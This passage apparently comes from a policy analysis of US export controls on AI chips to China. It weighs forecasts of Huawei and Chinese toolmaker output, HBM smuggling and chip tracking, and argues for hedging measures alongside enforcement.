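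Other dated forecasts will provide evidence earlier than the trigger levels do. Chris McGuire's report for the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia would grow faster even if Huawei doubled production to 4 million chips. A rise in that share in 2027 would show that he had underestimated Huawei, long before the share reached 10 per cent. The brokerage Bernstein expects Chinese toolmakers' share of China's chipmaking equipment market to rise from 28 per cent in 2026 to 52 per cent in 2028, according to the Vietnamese site Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. That would weaken American leverage over etching and deposition tools even if lithography stayed out of Chinese toolmakers' reach.

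### Shoring up the premise and preparing to lose it

The hypothetical numbers suggest that shaping actions, which protect the premise, and hedging actions, which prepare for its loss, are both worthwhile. Cutting the chance that the premise fails from 30 to 20 per cent lowers the risk of losing all four instruments from 12.4 to 8.3 per cent. Adding one unrelated safeguard that works half the time instead lowers the risk to 6.2 per cent, and doing both lowers it to 4.2 per cent.

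The most useful shaping action is probably to police high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as closely as finished chips, because each smuggled stack lets Huawei use some of SMIC's spare processor capacity. But Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, a trade worth more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

To improve chip tracking, the Bureau could read the recommender exemption narrowly and hire enough people to check how it is used. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to locate its chips, and it could make reporting a condition of further sales. To preserve allied cooperation, Washington could guarantee the Netherlands and Japan access to American AI models in return for limits on servicing chipmaking tools. Statutes would help Washington maintain its resolve, though the MATCH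 Act might damage the alliance while strengthening the controls.

Supporters of control tend to write about shaping and leave out hedging. In Anthropic's two published scenarios for 2028, Washington either tightens its controls and America keeps its compute advantage, or doesn't act and Chinese companies catch up. A third possibility is that Washington acts and Chinese factories succeed anyway. This is the fast-growth case in Rhodium Group's enforcement scenario, and more enforcement would not prepare the United States for it. Rhodium's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against fixating on whatever gives the United States its lead today.

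Good hedges work no matter who has the chips. Software companies can fix the weaknesses that each new model finds, and the two governments can build on their incident channel and the planned exchange on model testing. Inspectors can develop methods that don't need a list of chips. AI companies can adopt safety rules that apply whether or not they are ahead, like Anthropic's 14-day wait.

Most of these take longer to build than the warning time a signpost may give. CXMT could double its usable HBM output within a year if it solved its manufacturing problems, while the two governments have agreed on little more than an incident channel and further talks since September. Enforcement can wait until a tracking signpost reaches its trigger level, because a leak can be repaired, but hedges against a Chinese supply of good chips have to begin while the reading is still under 4 per cent.
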